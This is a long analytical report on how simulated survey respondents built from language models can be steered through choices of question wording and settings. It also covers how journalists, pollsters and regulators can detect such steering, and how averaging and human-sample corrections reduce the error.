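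In practice a chair has less power than this. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows that the theorem assumes voters choose the option they prefer in each pair, without looking ahead, even when they are almost indifferent. It also assumes the chair can hold as many votes as necessary, in any order. Under ordinary parliamentary procedure the existing policy enters the final vote, so the chair can only pick something that beats it, as in Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it offer. Feld and colleagues also proved that moving a group away from the centre of its opinions tends to take a long series of votes that swings wildly between positions.

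Voters who look ahead can restrain an agenda-setter who must announce the whole agenda in advance, but may not be able to restrain one who makes proposals one at a time. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) analysed a setter who tailors each proposal to the policy left in place by earlier votes. Under a condition that holds in many settings, this setter gets their favourite outcome even if the voters look ahead.

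The effect also occurs in practice. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew partly out of an upcoming vote in the researchers' large flying club on which aircraft to keep. The researchers concluded that controlling only the agenda is sometimes enough to control a group's decision, though they couldn't say exactly when. In a follow-up experiment by Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), the agenda was still a predominant factor in the outcome even though group members could discuss the options.

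### Changing what the issue is about

The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by changing the choice that people face. Drew, Endo and Noguchi distinguish it from rhetoric, the art of persuasion. Heresthetic lets likely losers win by exploiting attitudes that the audience already has.

The main example in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) is how the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 decided the way presidents would be chosen. The original plan was for the national legislature to elect the president. Delegates adopted that plan three times, and it was still in the second-to-last draft. Its supporters mostly wanted to keep the state governments out of federal appointments. Opponents kept inventing alternatives and raised a different concern, that a president who owed the job to the legislature couldn't be independent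 of it. The convention finally adopted one of their alternatives, a system of electors. Riker argued that once people judge a question by several standards, there is almost certainly no option that a majority prefers to every other.

Drew and Fahey (2018), in *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners*, describe reframing an issue as a way for policy-makers to win after persuasion has failed. A company that keeps getting an answer it doesn't want about religious jokes could ask instead whether users should be able to choose their own settings. People who disagree about the jokes might well agree that users should have that choice.

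### What carries over to a percentage

The official has power over the school budget because a "no" vote has consequences, which a survey answer usually doesn't. But a question about approval still implies an alternative, and the agenda-setter chooses it. If a pollster asked the three voters to choose between a $200 million budget and no budget, two thirds would pick the $200 million. A headline saying that two thirds back the $200 million budget would be accurate but misleading.

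McKelvey's theorem applies only to a series of votes in which losing options drop out. A survey that records everyone's full ranking has no such series, and the rankings would reveal the cycle. But an agenda-setter who publishes only one comparison can hide the cycle. In the joke example, the agenda-setter could report either that a two-thirds majority prefers refusing all the jokes to refusing some, or that another two-thirds majority prefers refusing none to refusing all. The theorem could apply to a simulated deliberation that decides through successive votes.

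Riker's idea is the easiest to apply here because asking people a different question doesn't require a vote. This overlaps with emphasis framing, although a new question can also change the options.

In the theorems, people's preferences are fixed and the agenda-setter changes only which options people compare. But rewording a question can change people's answers even when the options stay the same. An agenda-setter who runs a survey can therefore also look for the wording that gives the result they most prefer.

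### Trying a thousand versions

Testing wordings on people requires a separate sample for each version, so comparing 20 wordings with 1,000 people each takes 20,000 interviews. With simulated respondents, a program can run the same comparison in a loop, which is how *Survey Response Generation* could draw on 32 million answers. Simulated voters "always pick up the phone", as *Using AI for Political Polling* (Schneier on Security, 2024) puts it, so a strategist can ask them about different positions and small variations on each.

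To estimate roughly what this search can achieve, suppose the simulated results for different wordings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points. The table shows how far above the mean the most favourable wording's result is expected to be.

| Wordings tried | Standard deviations above average | Points above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 11 |
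| 100 | 2.51 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 19 |

Suppose the average wording gives 50% for refusing the jokes. An agenda-setter who tries 20 wordings can expect the highest result to be 61%, and one who tries 1,000 can expect 69%. The lowest results would be about 39% and 31%. The first 20 tries produce more than half of the shift that 1,000 can, so a determined pollster with a large budget could always have achieved much of this shift by polling people.

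The figures assume that the wordings are independent draws, which real rewordings seldom are. A thousand versions a model produces by swapping synonyms may contain only a few dozen different ideas. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, the gains are multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces them to about 8 points for 20 wordings and 14 for 1,000. Assuming a normal distribution may also exaggerate the extremes, since the agenda-setter has to discard any version that is obviously slanted.

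Searching for the best wording works better in a simulation because the results are less noisy. Suppose a pollster tests 20 wordings on 100 people each. Chance alone gives each result a standard error of 5 points, so the spread between versions grows from 6 points to √(36 + 25), or 7.8 points, and the best version appears to be about 15 points above average. Part of that lead is luck, so if the pollster repeats the winning version on a large new sample, the expected lead is only about 9 points. In a simulation with many varied personas and thousands of answers per wording, the winning version leads by about 11 points, and it will do so again in a rerun because almost none of the lead is luck.

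### Settings as well as wordings

An agenda-setter can also keep the question the same and vary everything else. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Cummins, who compared the 252 versions of a simulated sample, mentioned earlier, with real people's answers. Most, if not all, of the choices behind those versions would have been defensible in a published study.

The human data came from 85 people who completed two psychological scales. One measured how far they believed that people get what they deserve, and the other compared their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26. In the simulated samples it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive correlation, none, or a negative one.

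Small changes in temperature were enough to steer the result. The most accurate version, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave a correlation of 0.24. At 1.5 the correlation was −0.18, and at 0.5 it was zero. The average across all versions was 0.21, close to the human figure, so the main danger is picking a single version.

The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulated correlations differed from the human ones. That uncertainty can't explain why the simulations differed so much from one another, because they all imitated the same 85 people. Random variation in the models' output wasn't the main reason either, since the range was just as wide among the simulations run at a temperature of zero.

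Cummins then returned to the third study in *Out of One, Many*, which had tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce the relationships between eleven facts about American voters. The pattern in the original simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins tried 66 new versions of the simulation on 500 of the same voters. Some models refused to guess a person's race, age or gender, which left 53 usable versions. Their correlations with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

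No set-up was best at everything. GPT-3.5 with a temperature of 1.5 and full personal details did best in the second test but was in the bottom third on the main measure in the first. Newer models didn't do better than older ones. Someone who wants to defend a particular set-up can therefore probably find a test in which it did well.

These figures are correlations, so they can't be converted into points on an opinion poll. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) gives a sense of how large the errors can be in percentage points. It reports a test by the pollster G. Elliott Morris and Verasight in which different models missed the real figures for Donald Trump's approval and voting intention by 4 to 23 points. An agenda-setter who knew the direction of each model's error could pick one that favored the result they wanted.

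The effects of wording and settings can also add up. Suppose that, besides the 6-point spread between wordings, results vary between settings with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the two effects don't interact. The best of 20 wordings then adds about 11 points, and the best of 50 settings adds about 18. Combining them gives a result about 29 points above average after about 70 tests.

### Selection that nobody intends

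A research team can steer the result without planning to. Suppose the team expects a majority to want the chatbot to refuse religious jokes, and the first simulation gives 44%. The team looks for a mistake and finds that the question was a little ambiguous, as most questions are. It rewrites the question, adds religion to the personas and reruns the simulation, and it stops looking for mistakes once the result looks sensible.

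If the team stops at the first result at least 6 points above the average, each attempt has a 16% chance of success, so the team will need about six attempts on average. Each change may be an improvement, but the stopping rule biases the result, because the team wouldn't have searched in the same way after a result it expected. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths, and Cummins fears that social scientists are "sleepwalking" into it with simulated samples.

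Even an honest attempt to choose the best version can go wrong. Cummins picked the version of the first simulation that best matched one half of the human data, with an error of 0.003. In the other half, the same version gave a correlation of −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.36. The same procedure worked well with the larger sample of voters. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell deliberate steering from an accident like this.

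### Wordings that move real people

Instead of publishing the simulated percentage, an agenda-setter could use the simulation to find a wording that would sway people, then run an ordinary poll with it. The poll's figures would come from real people, and it could have an excellent sample and a full account of its methods, but readers would not see the wordings that the pollster had rejected.

This is harder to do, because a wording that sways a model may not sway people. Suppose the effects of reasonable wordings on human answers have a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the model doubles each effect and adds unrelated movement with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier example of how models exaggerate. The simulated results then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 5²), or 6.4 points. Out of 1,000 wordings, the one that does best in the simulation will be about 21 points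 above average there but only about 4 points above average among people. Testing all 1,000 on people without error would find one about 6.5 points above average. The simulation therefore provides more than half of the possible gain at almost no cost, and a gain of 4 points is enough to turn 48% support into a majority.

The evidence that models can guide such a search is indirect. GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments well, but those experiments mostly compared texts designed to have different effects, not near-equivalent wordings. Cummins cites contrary evidence from Schröder and colleagues (2025), who reworded moral scenarios so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. People changed their judgments, but the models gave almost the same ratings. A search with such a model could therefore miss small wording changes that matter to people. A direct test would have a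 model pick the most favourable of many survey wordings, then compare people's answers to that wording with their answers to some of the rejected ones. None of the studies described so far did this.

### What campaigns do with simulated voters

Campaigns routinely test messages, and they can question simulated voters as often as they like. Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) quotes a strategist whose team had run "simple experiments" with simulated focus groups, including one that asked simulated swing voters and Trump supporters about Trump running again. The strategist found the answers indistinguishable from those of real people, but this describes how the answers read and doesn't show that they were accurate.

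During the 2024 British election, the polling company Ipsos showed campaign material to AI personas. Ipsos reports in *Marginal Moments* that reading statements by local candidates led four in five personas to prefer a candidate from a party they hadn't previously favoured. Summaries of news about the televised debates had little effect. Real voters are probably harder to sway, since many seats are safe for one party. Ipsos warns that personas can't fully replicate how people make decisions and recommends them mainly for early creative work.

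*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest discussion of what campaigns should do. It proposes rules and presents no new data. The researchers ask what a focus group is for, how much harm a wrong answer would do and how closely the simulated voters are based on real ones. Under their proposal, a party that wants to learn how people form their views by talking to each other must always use real people. If it wants to compare messages, it can use simulations to narrow the list, but it needs evidence from real people before spending money on advertising.

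In an invented example, a party has three messages for swing voters. A simulation ranks message A first, but live groups respond more strongly to message B, so the party chooses B. This use of a simulation works the same way as a search for the most favourable wording, since both pick the best of many versions. A party that chooses a slogan this way has found one that might work, but it misleads people if it publishes the winning percentage as public opinion.

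Novelli and colleagues also worry about deception within a party. A faction might commission simulations until one gives the result it wants, which they call "results shopping". They present this as a temptation that could emerge, not as something they have observed. But they cite research on focus groups of real people, which found that British Labour Party insiders selectively used or leaked findings to steer internal debates. They would also ban some uses outright, such as simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, or using personas to refine messages meant to keep people from voting.

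It is unclear whether campaigns already do this. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin for *AI polls are fake polls* that if anyone was using simulated voters in a campaign, "people are keeping it incredibly quiet," though he would hear mostly about Democratic campaigns. In August 2026 Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology, told Karpas that a few Senate campaigns might experiment with simulated voters in that year's elections, but that she expected wider use in the 2028 presidential race. Governments may be using them too. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes public bodies modelling how rural voters could react to climate legislation. A ministry that runs such a model may also be promoting the law, which would give it a reason to prefer some answers.

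Simulated answers have reached the public without clear labels, as with the Aaru figure that Axios published. Silver Bulletin also describes a poll in which the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents. The agents made up 23% of the combined sample, so if they had favoured something by 20 points more than the people did, they would have raised the result by almost 5 points. There is no evidence in either case that anyone chose the simulated answers for their effect on the result.

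There appears to be no documented case of an agenda-setter deliberately trying many versions of a simulated survey and publishing the most favourable one, or of a pollster using a simulation to find a slanted wording and then putting it to real people. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because the discarded versions would exist only on the agenda-setter's own computer.

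## How steering can be detected

Outsiders rarely see the versions that an agenda-setter discarded, so an auditor, such as a journalist, rival pollster or regulator, may have only the published report to work from. Some auditors also have the prompt and access to the same model, or the money to question real people.

### Working from the report alone

Suppose a company uses a language model to simulate a survey and announces that 61% of British adults want its chatbot to refuse jokes about religion. If readers knew that this was the highest result from 20 wordings, they could subtract the expected gain from choosing the highest, about 11 points. The company's report would therefore be most informative if it listed every version tried, with the results. If it didn't, the exact prompt, model version and settings would at least let others rerun the simulation.

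In May 2026 a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) published a checklist with two tiers of disclosures for studies that use AI. Researchers should always make the required disclosures when a model has acted as an interviewer, respondent or analyst. The enhanced disclosures are for studies that others may want to reproduce, and the task force urges journals to insist on them.

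| Tier | Item | What the researcher reports |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Task | Whether the model interviewed people, stood in for them, or processed the data |
| Required | Description | What the model did, in plain language |
| Required | Oversight | Which of the model's work people checked, and how |
| Required | Human respondents | How many people answered, with simulated answers labelled as such |
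| Enhanced | Access | Whether the researcher used the model directly, through its maker's own chatbot or inside another company's product |
| Enhanced | Third-party product | Which product, and whether its vendor discloses details of the model |
| Enhanced | Dates | When the researcher used the model |
| Enhanced | Memory | Whether earlier exchanges could influence later ones |
| Enhanced | Interview archive | Whether transcripts are available, if a model did the interviewing |
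| Enhanced | Known biases | Any that could plausibly affect the results |
| Enhanced | Reasons | Why the researcher chose this model and this form of access |
| Enhanced | Model | Name, version, and whether it is open or proprietary |
| Enhanced | Fine-tuning | Whether the model had extra training for survey work, and on what data |
| Enhanced | Retrieval | Which documents the model could look things up in |
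| Enhanced | Settings | Temperature, random seed, number of runs and any other non-default choice |
| Enhanced | Prompts | The exact text if possible, otherwise a general description |
| Enhanced | System-wide instructions | Any that governed the model throughout |
| Enhanced | Code | The scripts that called the model, where feasible |

An auditor can learn very little from the required tier of disclosure alone. The task force's sample statement for a simulated study includes the number of synthetic responses (500), the date, the characteristics the responses were meant to match, the product's name and confirmation that researchers reviewed the output. It also includes a warning that nobody can calculate a margin of error for such data. It leaves out the model's name and the prompt, so a company could follow the example and readers still couldn't rerun the study.

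AAPOR's ethics code is stricter about wording. Members voted on a revision in May (AAPOR, *Your Vote Matters*, 2026), and the amended version is dated June. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to publish the exact wording of every question "from which results are reported", any earlier context likely to influence the answers, and any instructions to chatbots. Researchers must also explain how they generated simulated answers, and they may not call such data a poll or survey.

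But a discarded wording is not one "from which results are reported", and neither tier of the checklist mentions discarded versions. The "number of runs" under settings seems to mean repeats of a single set-up. The task force also generally exempts what it calls AI as a colleague, which includes help with writing questions, because readers can inspect the finished questionnaire. Readers can judge whether a question looks slanted, but they can't tell that it was the most favourable of a thousand versions. The task force likens testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents to a colleague's help, so an agenda-setter who found a wording that way and then polled real people with it could argue that the simulation needed no mention.

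The search would still break AAPOR's code, which forbids knowingly choosing methods that yield misleading conclusions. AAPOR members have promised that, in a formal investigation, they will provide enough detail for another researcher to evaluate the study. That could reveal the discarded versions, but someone would first need a reason to complain.

### Rerunning the question

An auditor who has the prompt and the model can check how unusual the published wording is. The auditor first collects k other versions from the wording set, without looking at how the model answers them. The auditor then puts all of them, and the published version, to the same personas with the same settings. If the company chose its wording without regard to the result, the published version is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability that an innocent choice would look at least this extreme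 is then

p = (1 + number of the k wordings with a result at least as extreme)/(k + 1)

Each 1 in the formula stands for the published wording. For example, if 4 of 99 other wordings produce at least as much support for refusal as the published one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. The auditor has to decide beforehand which direction counts as extreme, based on which result the company would prefer. If that is unclear, the auditor can double the smaller of the two one-sided values. With k other wordings, p can't fall below 1/(k + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 wordings and 0.01 for 99.

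The test often misses a modest search. The best of 20 random wordings is on average at the 95th percentile of all wordings (20/21), but it has only an 18% chance of being in the top 1% (1 − 0.99²⁰). The table assumes that the auditor has a very large set of wordings. With 99 wordings, this chance falls to 17%.

| Wordings the company tried | Average percentile of the most favourable | Caught by a 5% test | Caught by a 1% test |
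|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 83 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 95 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99 | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Trying 20 wordings can produce more than half of the shift that trying 1,000 can. An agenda-setter who knows about the test can also pick a wording at the 80th percentile instead of the best one. If results vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 6 points, that choice still gains 5 points over the average wording, and p will be 0.2, which is too high to suggest steering.

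Testing several questions from the same company makes steering much easier to detect. If the company is not steering, the percentile of each published wording is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so it has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 100/√12, or 28.9. The average over ten independent questions then has a standard error of 28.9/√10, or 9.1. If the company published the best of 20 wordings every time, the average would be about 95, which is five standard errors above 50. A more cautious company that always picked the wording at the 80th percentile would still have an average more than three standard errors above 50.

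A company that steers only the questions it cares about is harder to catch. If it steers two of the ten, the expected average is 59, just one standard error above 50. An auditor might do better to test only the questions where the company has the most at stake, provided the auditor picks them before seeing any results.

### Specification curves

A specification curve shows the result of every defensible combination of model, temperature, personas and other choices, sorted from lowest to highest, and marks which choices produced each result. An auditor can then see where the published result falls.

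Cummins drew such curves for the two sets of simulations described earlier. In the set based on *Out of One, Many*, the original simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern, which was above the new versions' median of 0.58 but well below the best of them. This was not extreme enough to suggest that anyone had searched for a high correlation.

A curve can also mislead by leaving out versions that failed. When Cummins dropped the questions that some models had refused to answer, the 13 unusable versions became usable, and the lowest correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.01. One version that had been usable from the start still had complete answers for only 6 of the 500 voters.

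Checking wordings and settings together can reveal a search that either check alone would miss. In the earlier invented example, a company combined the best of 20 wordings with the best of 50 settings. Its result was about 29 points above average, and the standard deviation over all combinations was 10 points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the published combination is at about the 99.8th percentile, and a test at the 1% level would catch this company about 90% of the time, compared with 18% for a test of the wording alone.

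However, people don't choose settings at random. Most leave the temperature at its default, so an extreme result at the default is weak evidence that someone searched for settings that would produce it. An unusual temperature with no explanation is more suspicious. The checklist's item on reasons is therefore more useful than it looks, and would be even more useful if it covered settings as well as the choice of model.

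### What validation frameworks can detect

Researchers published several frameworks in 2026 for deciding whether to trust a simulated sample. These frameworks mostly address unintentional errors, so their checks catch only some kinds of steering.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) recommends running every prompt ten times and measuring how well the runs agree with one another, with other models and with people. Repeating the prompt would expose a company that ran it many times and published the most favourable run, although with 1,000 independent answers per run, the best of 20 runs is only about 3 percentage points above average. It would not expose a company that searched for a favourable prompt, because a slanted prompt can give the same answer ten times. In the paper's own test, six models gave consistent answers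 about security work that differed systematically from those of professionals, although one of the comparisons included only six professionals.

In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) argue that simulated survey answers should be checked according to how they will be used. Researchers who need to predict individuals should compare each simulated answer with that person's real one. Those who want to publish a percentage should compare the overall distributions, and those who study differences between groups should check that the simulation preserves them. The paper applies these checks to four models, using a 2024 European survey on attitudes to AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals best, while other models sometimes came closer to the real spread of opinion. The researchers refuse to merge the checks into one score, because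 any weighting would be arbitrary. This lets a seller advertise whichever check its product passed, so an auditor should ask which one the company had planned to use.

The AAPOR task force proposes four criteria: validity, performance, sensitivity and reliability. Sensitivity is the closest to what an auditor of steering needs, because it covers how much results change with the model and how the researcher uses it. The task force sets no threshold for any of the criteria and leaves the checking to the researcher, who may be the one steering the results.

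A company can also validate a model honestly on some questions and then cite that validation to support its results on others. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) examine the common practice of trusting a model on new questions because it matched people on earlier ones, and argue that no amount of such partial evidence can rule out a systematic bias on the new question. For example, a model's good match on how people vote doesn't show that its figure about religious jokes is right.

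### Asking people both versions

A model can respond to a change in wording that would not affect people. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Cui and others, who compared 156 published studies with simulated versions of them. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But where people had shown no significant effect, the models showed one in up to 83% of cases. A rank test on a model can therefore detect a search over wordings without showing whether the chosen wording sways people.

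To find that out, the auditor can run a split ballot, giving half of a human sample the published wording and the other half a rival wording. In the invented example, the two wordings about religious jokes moved people's answers by 14 points. With about 200 people per version, the auditor would detect a gap that large four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 4-point gap equally often would require about 2,450 people per version.

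The result of a split ballot can depend on which alternative wording it tests. In 2015 the British government planned a referendum asking "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. Critics objected that this would give the more attractive word, "yes", to the side that wanted to stay. YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015) reports a split ballot in which half the sample answered this question and the other half answered one about leaving, so that "yes" meant leaving. Staying led by 7 points in the first version and 8 in the second. With just over 2,300 people per version, chance could produce a difference of up to about 6 points, so there was no sign that the word "yes" helped either side.

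Other pollsters kept the question about remaining but compared it with a version whose answers named both outcomes. According to Number Cruncher's *UK EU referendum*, the lead for staying was smaller with the second version, falling from 18 points to 10 in an ICM poll and from 27 to 18 in a ComRes poll. The samples were small, but the two drops are very similar. An auditor who had tried only YouGov's alternative would have concluded that the original question did not steer answers. Leave won by just under 4 points, but nobody can say whether the wording effect, measured a year before the vote, lasted through the campaign.

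### Testing referendum questions before the vote

Checking a question's wording before anyone knows the results avoids having to prove afterwards that someone searched for a wording that produced the answer they wanted. Britain already checks referendum questions in advance. The Electoral Commission, an independent body, must by law report on whether voters can understand any referendum question in a bill before Parliament (Electoral Commission, 2015). Its guidelines also say that a question should be neutral, so it should not mislead voters or encourage them to view one answer more favourably. To assess a question, the commission interviews members of the public, consults plain-language experts and asks campaigners for their views.

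For the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence, the Scottish government first proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission hired Ipsos to test it on 203 people in interviews and 62 in focus groups. *Referendum on Scottish Independence* reports that participants found the question easy to understand, but that both supporters and opponents of independence thought "Do you agree" nudged voters towards yes. Participants expected the effect to be small and limited to voters who were very undecided or "easily led". The question on the ballot became "Should Scotland be an independent country?"

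Interviews show which words people notice, but these may not be the words that influence them most. The Scottish Affairs Committee (2012), a committee of the UK Parliament, had published results from 3,900 Scottish adults. Support for independence was 41% with "Do you agree", 39% with "Do you agree or disagree", and 33% when the question named staying in the United Kingdom as the alternative. Adding "or disagree" to the phrase people complained about lowered support by 2 points, and naming the alternative lowered it by another 6. The commission removed the phrase after its test, but the final question still didn't name the alternative.

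In 2015 the UK Electoral Commission advised Parliament to name both outcomes in the EU referendum question by adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing the yes and no answers with remaining and leaving. It didn't think the original question was significantly leading, but it worried that people who wanted to leave might not accept a result based on it. In 2013 it had offered Parliament both wordings as acceptable options. It said it had changed its advice partly because of campaigners' views, which had not been available then.

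This is a good argument for letting rival sides help to write a question, since each has a strong incentive to spot what favours the other. The Scottish Affairs Committee had similarly suggested that the parties propose a wording together or, if they couldn't agree, submit their own versions for the commission to test. The committee was hardly neutral, as its chair spoke of "Separatists" and an attempt to "rig the vote", but that need not matter when an independent body tests every version. For the question about religious jokes, a free-speech group and a religious organisation could each write a version, and the company could commit to publishing the results of both.

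Nobody has a legal duty to test survey questions in this way, but researchers can register their plans. Cummins advises that, before generating anything, they record the simulation's intended use, the human data they will compare it with, the measure of success and, ideally, all the set-ups. The Baltimore researchers registered their predictions before residents took the survey.

Registration is a weaker safeguard when a language model supplies the answers, because a company can run a thousand simulations in an afternoon, register the wording that gave the result it wanted and repeat the study the next day. To prevent this, the company could register 20 wordings and let an outsider draw one at random. The provider of the model may also have records of how many requests the company sent, but AAPOR doesn't ask researchers to disclose them.

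### What an audit can miss

All these tests depend on someone deciding which wordings are fair, and an auditor can abuse that power too. A critic who fills the wording set with versions that favour free speech can make almost any figure for refusal look extreme. Before running the tests, auditors should therefore publish their wording sets and give people on different sides a chance to object.

A wording that is fair in one setting may be unfair in another. In 2021, Ford, Johns and Garry gave 2,837 Scottish members of an internet panel one of three questions about independence. Support was highest with "Do you agree", lower with the question from the 2014 referendum, and lowest when the choice was to remain in or leave the United Kingdom. The gap between the highest and lowest was only just statistically significant. The Electoral Commission had chosen the words "remain" and "leave" in 2015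 because they seemed balanced. By 2021 they reminded Scots of the European referendum, in which most of them had wanted to remain. Unionists also favoured these words for a second vote on independence.

A bias that every wording shares doesn't change how the published wording ranks among its paraphrases, so a figure at the 50th percentile can still be 10 points off. An auditor might ask a model to paraphrase "Should the chatbot refuse to write jokes that mock a religion?" a hundred times and find that the published version ranks in the middle. But most of the paraphrases will probably keep the ideas of refusing and mockery, so the whole set may lean towards refusal. The model may also be wrong about the public under every wording, as Mistral was about loneliness in Poland under all three introductions.

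Paraphrasing the questions also cannot reveal an issue that the agenda-setter left out. If a company asks about its chatbot's jokes to avoid asking what the chatbot does with people's data, the questions about jokes can pass every test. An auditor would need to compare the company's chosen issues with a separate list, perhaps drawn from user complaints.

Steering also becomes harder to detect over time if a company used a commercial model. The company can report the exact version and settings, but the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone investigates, as OpenAI did with the one Bisbee and colleagues used in April 2023. An auditor would then have to test a newer version, which may rank the wordings differently. Openly available models don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy.

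Even a correct finding that a wording is extreme doesn't show that anyone intended it. A pollster may keep an old question about spending on "welfare" so that the answers remain comparable with earlier years, though that wording would rank near the bottom of most wording sets. A company may begin every question with "Should the chatbot refuse" out of habit, which would push all ten of its percentiles in the same direction even if it never searched for a favorable wording. A team may also search without meaning to, by revising its question until the answer looks sensible.

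Chance also produces false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 published figures, 50 of which were chosen as the most favorable result from 20 wordings, while the other 950 were not selected this way. A test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 9 of the 50 and 9 or 10 of the 950, so about half of the accusations would be false. The auditor can fairly report that a flagged figure depends on an unusual wording, and can ask the company for its records. The auditor would need the discarded runs, or messages about them, to show that the company meant to steer the result.

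## How the error can be reduced and reported

Before an audit, a company can reduce the variance due to wording by averaging its results over several wordings. It can also use a sample of real people to remove the model's own bias. Neither method determines which wordings are fair or whether to publish one number or several.

### Averaging over wordings and orders

Using more wordings reduces the part of the mean squared error that comes from differences between wordings (the s²/k term), but not the bias the wordings share. In the invented example about religious jokes, the simulation's estimates of 81% and 44% differ from the 55% target by 26 and 11 points. Their average, 62.5%, differs from it by 7.5 points, which is the shared bias.

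Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show why adding personas does not substitute for adding wordings. Their simulated shoppers read a customer's remark about wanting sneakers and said whether they would buy the product too. Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of the remark into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half to the other. Both halves were about sneakers, so any preference was a false alarm. With 10 personas, a standard test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gave them up to 32% of the time. With 50 personas, the rate was above 50% for most of the ten models.

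The false alarms arise because a paraphrase tends to shift all the personas' answers in the same direction, while the standard test treats each persona as independent evidence. Helm and Priebe average over the personas for each wording and treat the wordings as the independent units, which kept false alarms close to 5%. With a fixed budget, they advise adding wordings before adding personas or repeats. With 50 personas and one of the Mistral models, asking 20 wordings 5 times each always detected a real difference between sneakers and boots, while asking 5 wordings 20 times each detected it about half the time.

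Part of that contrast comes from the test itself, which compares the result with those produced by randomly changing signs. Five wordings allow only 32 combinations of signs, and two of these are always at least as extreme as the observed result, so the exact p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. A researcher needs at least six wordings to reach the usual 5% level.

Averaging over option orders works in the same way, although if a model strongly prefers one letter, its averaged answers will drift towards an even split. Rewording the instructions helps less. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* gave four models a second version of the instructions for estimating survey results. Each model's errors under the two versions correlated at 0.82 to 0.94, so averaging the two sets of estimates made them worth only 2 to 9% more human respondents. Rewording the survey questions themselves might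 produce more varied errors, but the paper did not test this.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) finds that tuning the prompt to make each simulated person more accurate can worsen the fit to the overall distribution of answers. For example, if 70% of a group would say yes, a model that answers yes for everyone is right about 70% of them but makes the group look unanimous. Answering yes for a random 70% gives the correct split but is right about only 58% of the group.

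### Correcting the model with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses real people's answers to measure a model's bias and subtract it. The corrected figure is

(1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

Here f(X) is the model's answer for a person with characteristics X. The first term is the average of the model's answers over a large file of N people, such as census records, that gives their characteristics but not their opinions. The second term is the average difference between each person's real answer Y and the model's answer in a survey of n people. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) connects this to the difference estimator, a classical survey technique.

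Suppose the survey happens to include too many churchgoers, and 64% of its participants want the chatbot to refuse the jokes, compared with 62% of the population. The model predicts 83% for the people in the survey and 81% for the whole file. The corrected figure is 81 + (64 − 83), or 62%. The model overstates support by 19 points in both groups, so that bias cancels, and the 2-point difference between its predictions corrects for the extra churchgoers.

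The correction makes the estimate more precise only if the model's errors vary less than people's answers do. With a very large file and well-scaled predictions, a survey of n people becomes as precise as one of n/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in answers that the model predicts. An R² of 0.10 improves precision as much as 11% more interviews would, and an R² of 0.40 as much as 67% more.

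The method assumes that the survey and the file represent the same population and record characteristics in the same way. The model must not have learned from the answers used to correct it, and the survey must be large enough to measure the average difference reliably. If people who refused the survey hold different opinions, and the weights don't account for this, the corrected result will be biased. The model must also answer under the same conditions in both terms. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) notes that f(X) is shorthand for the model's prediction under one chosen set of prompts and settings.

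### Splitting the human sample across wordings

In the invented example, the model gives 81% under the first wording, the measured difference is −19 points, and the corrected figure is 62%. This matches how people would answer that wording, but it is 7 points above the target of 55%. The correction removes M − H, the gap between the model and people, and leaves H − T, the effect of the wording on people. A larger human sample would only make the 62% estimate more precise.

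To reduce the second part, the company has to give different wordings to random parts of its human sample and correct the simulation separately for each wording. The correction for the second wording raises the simulated figure from 44% to 48%, and the average of the two corrected figures is 55%. This equals the target, which the example defines as the average over both wordings.

Splitting the sample between the two wordings barely reduces precision. The standard error is 1.5 points if 1,000 people all answer the first wording, and the standard error of the average is 1.6 points if 500 answer each. With the split, the company also learns that the change in wording shifts the result by 14 points, give or take 6.

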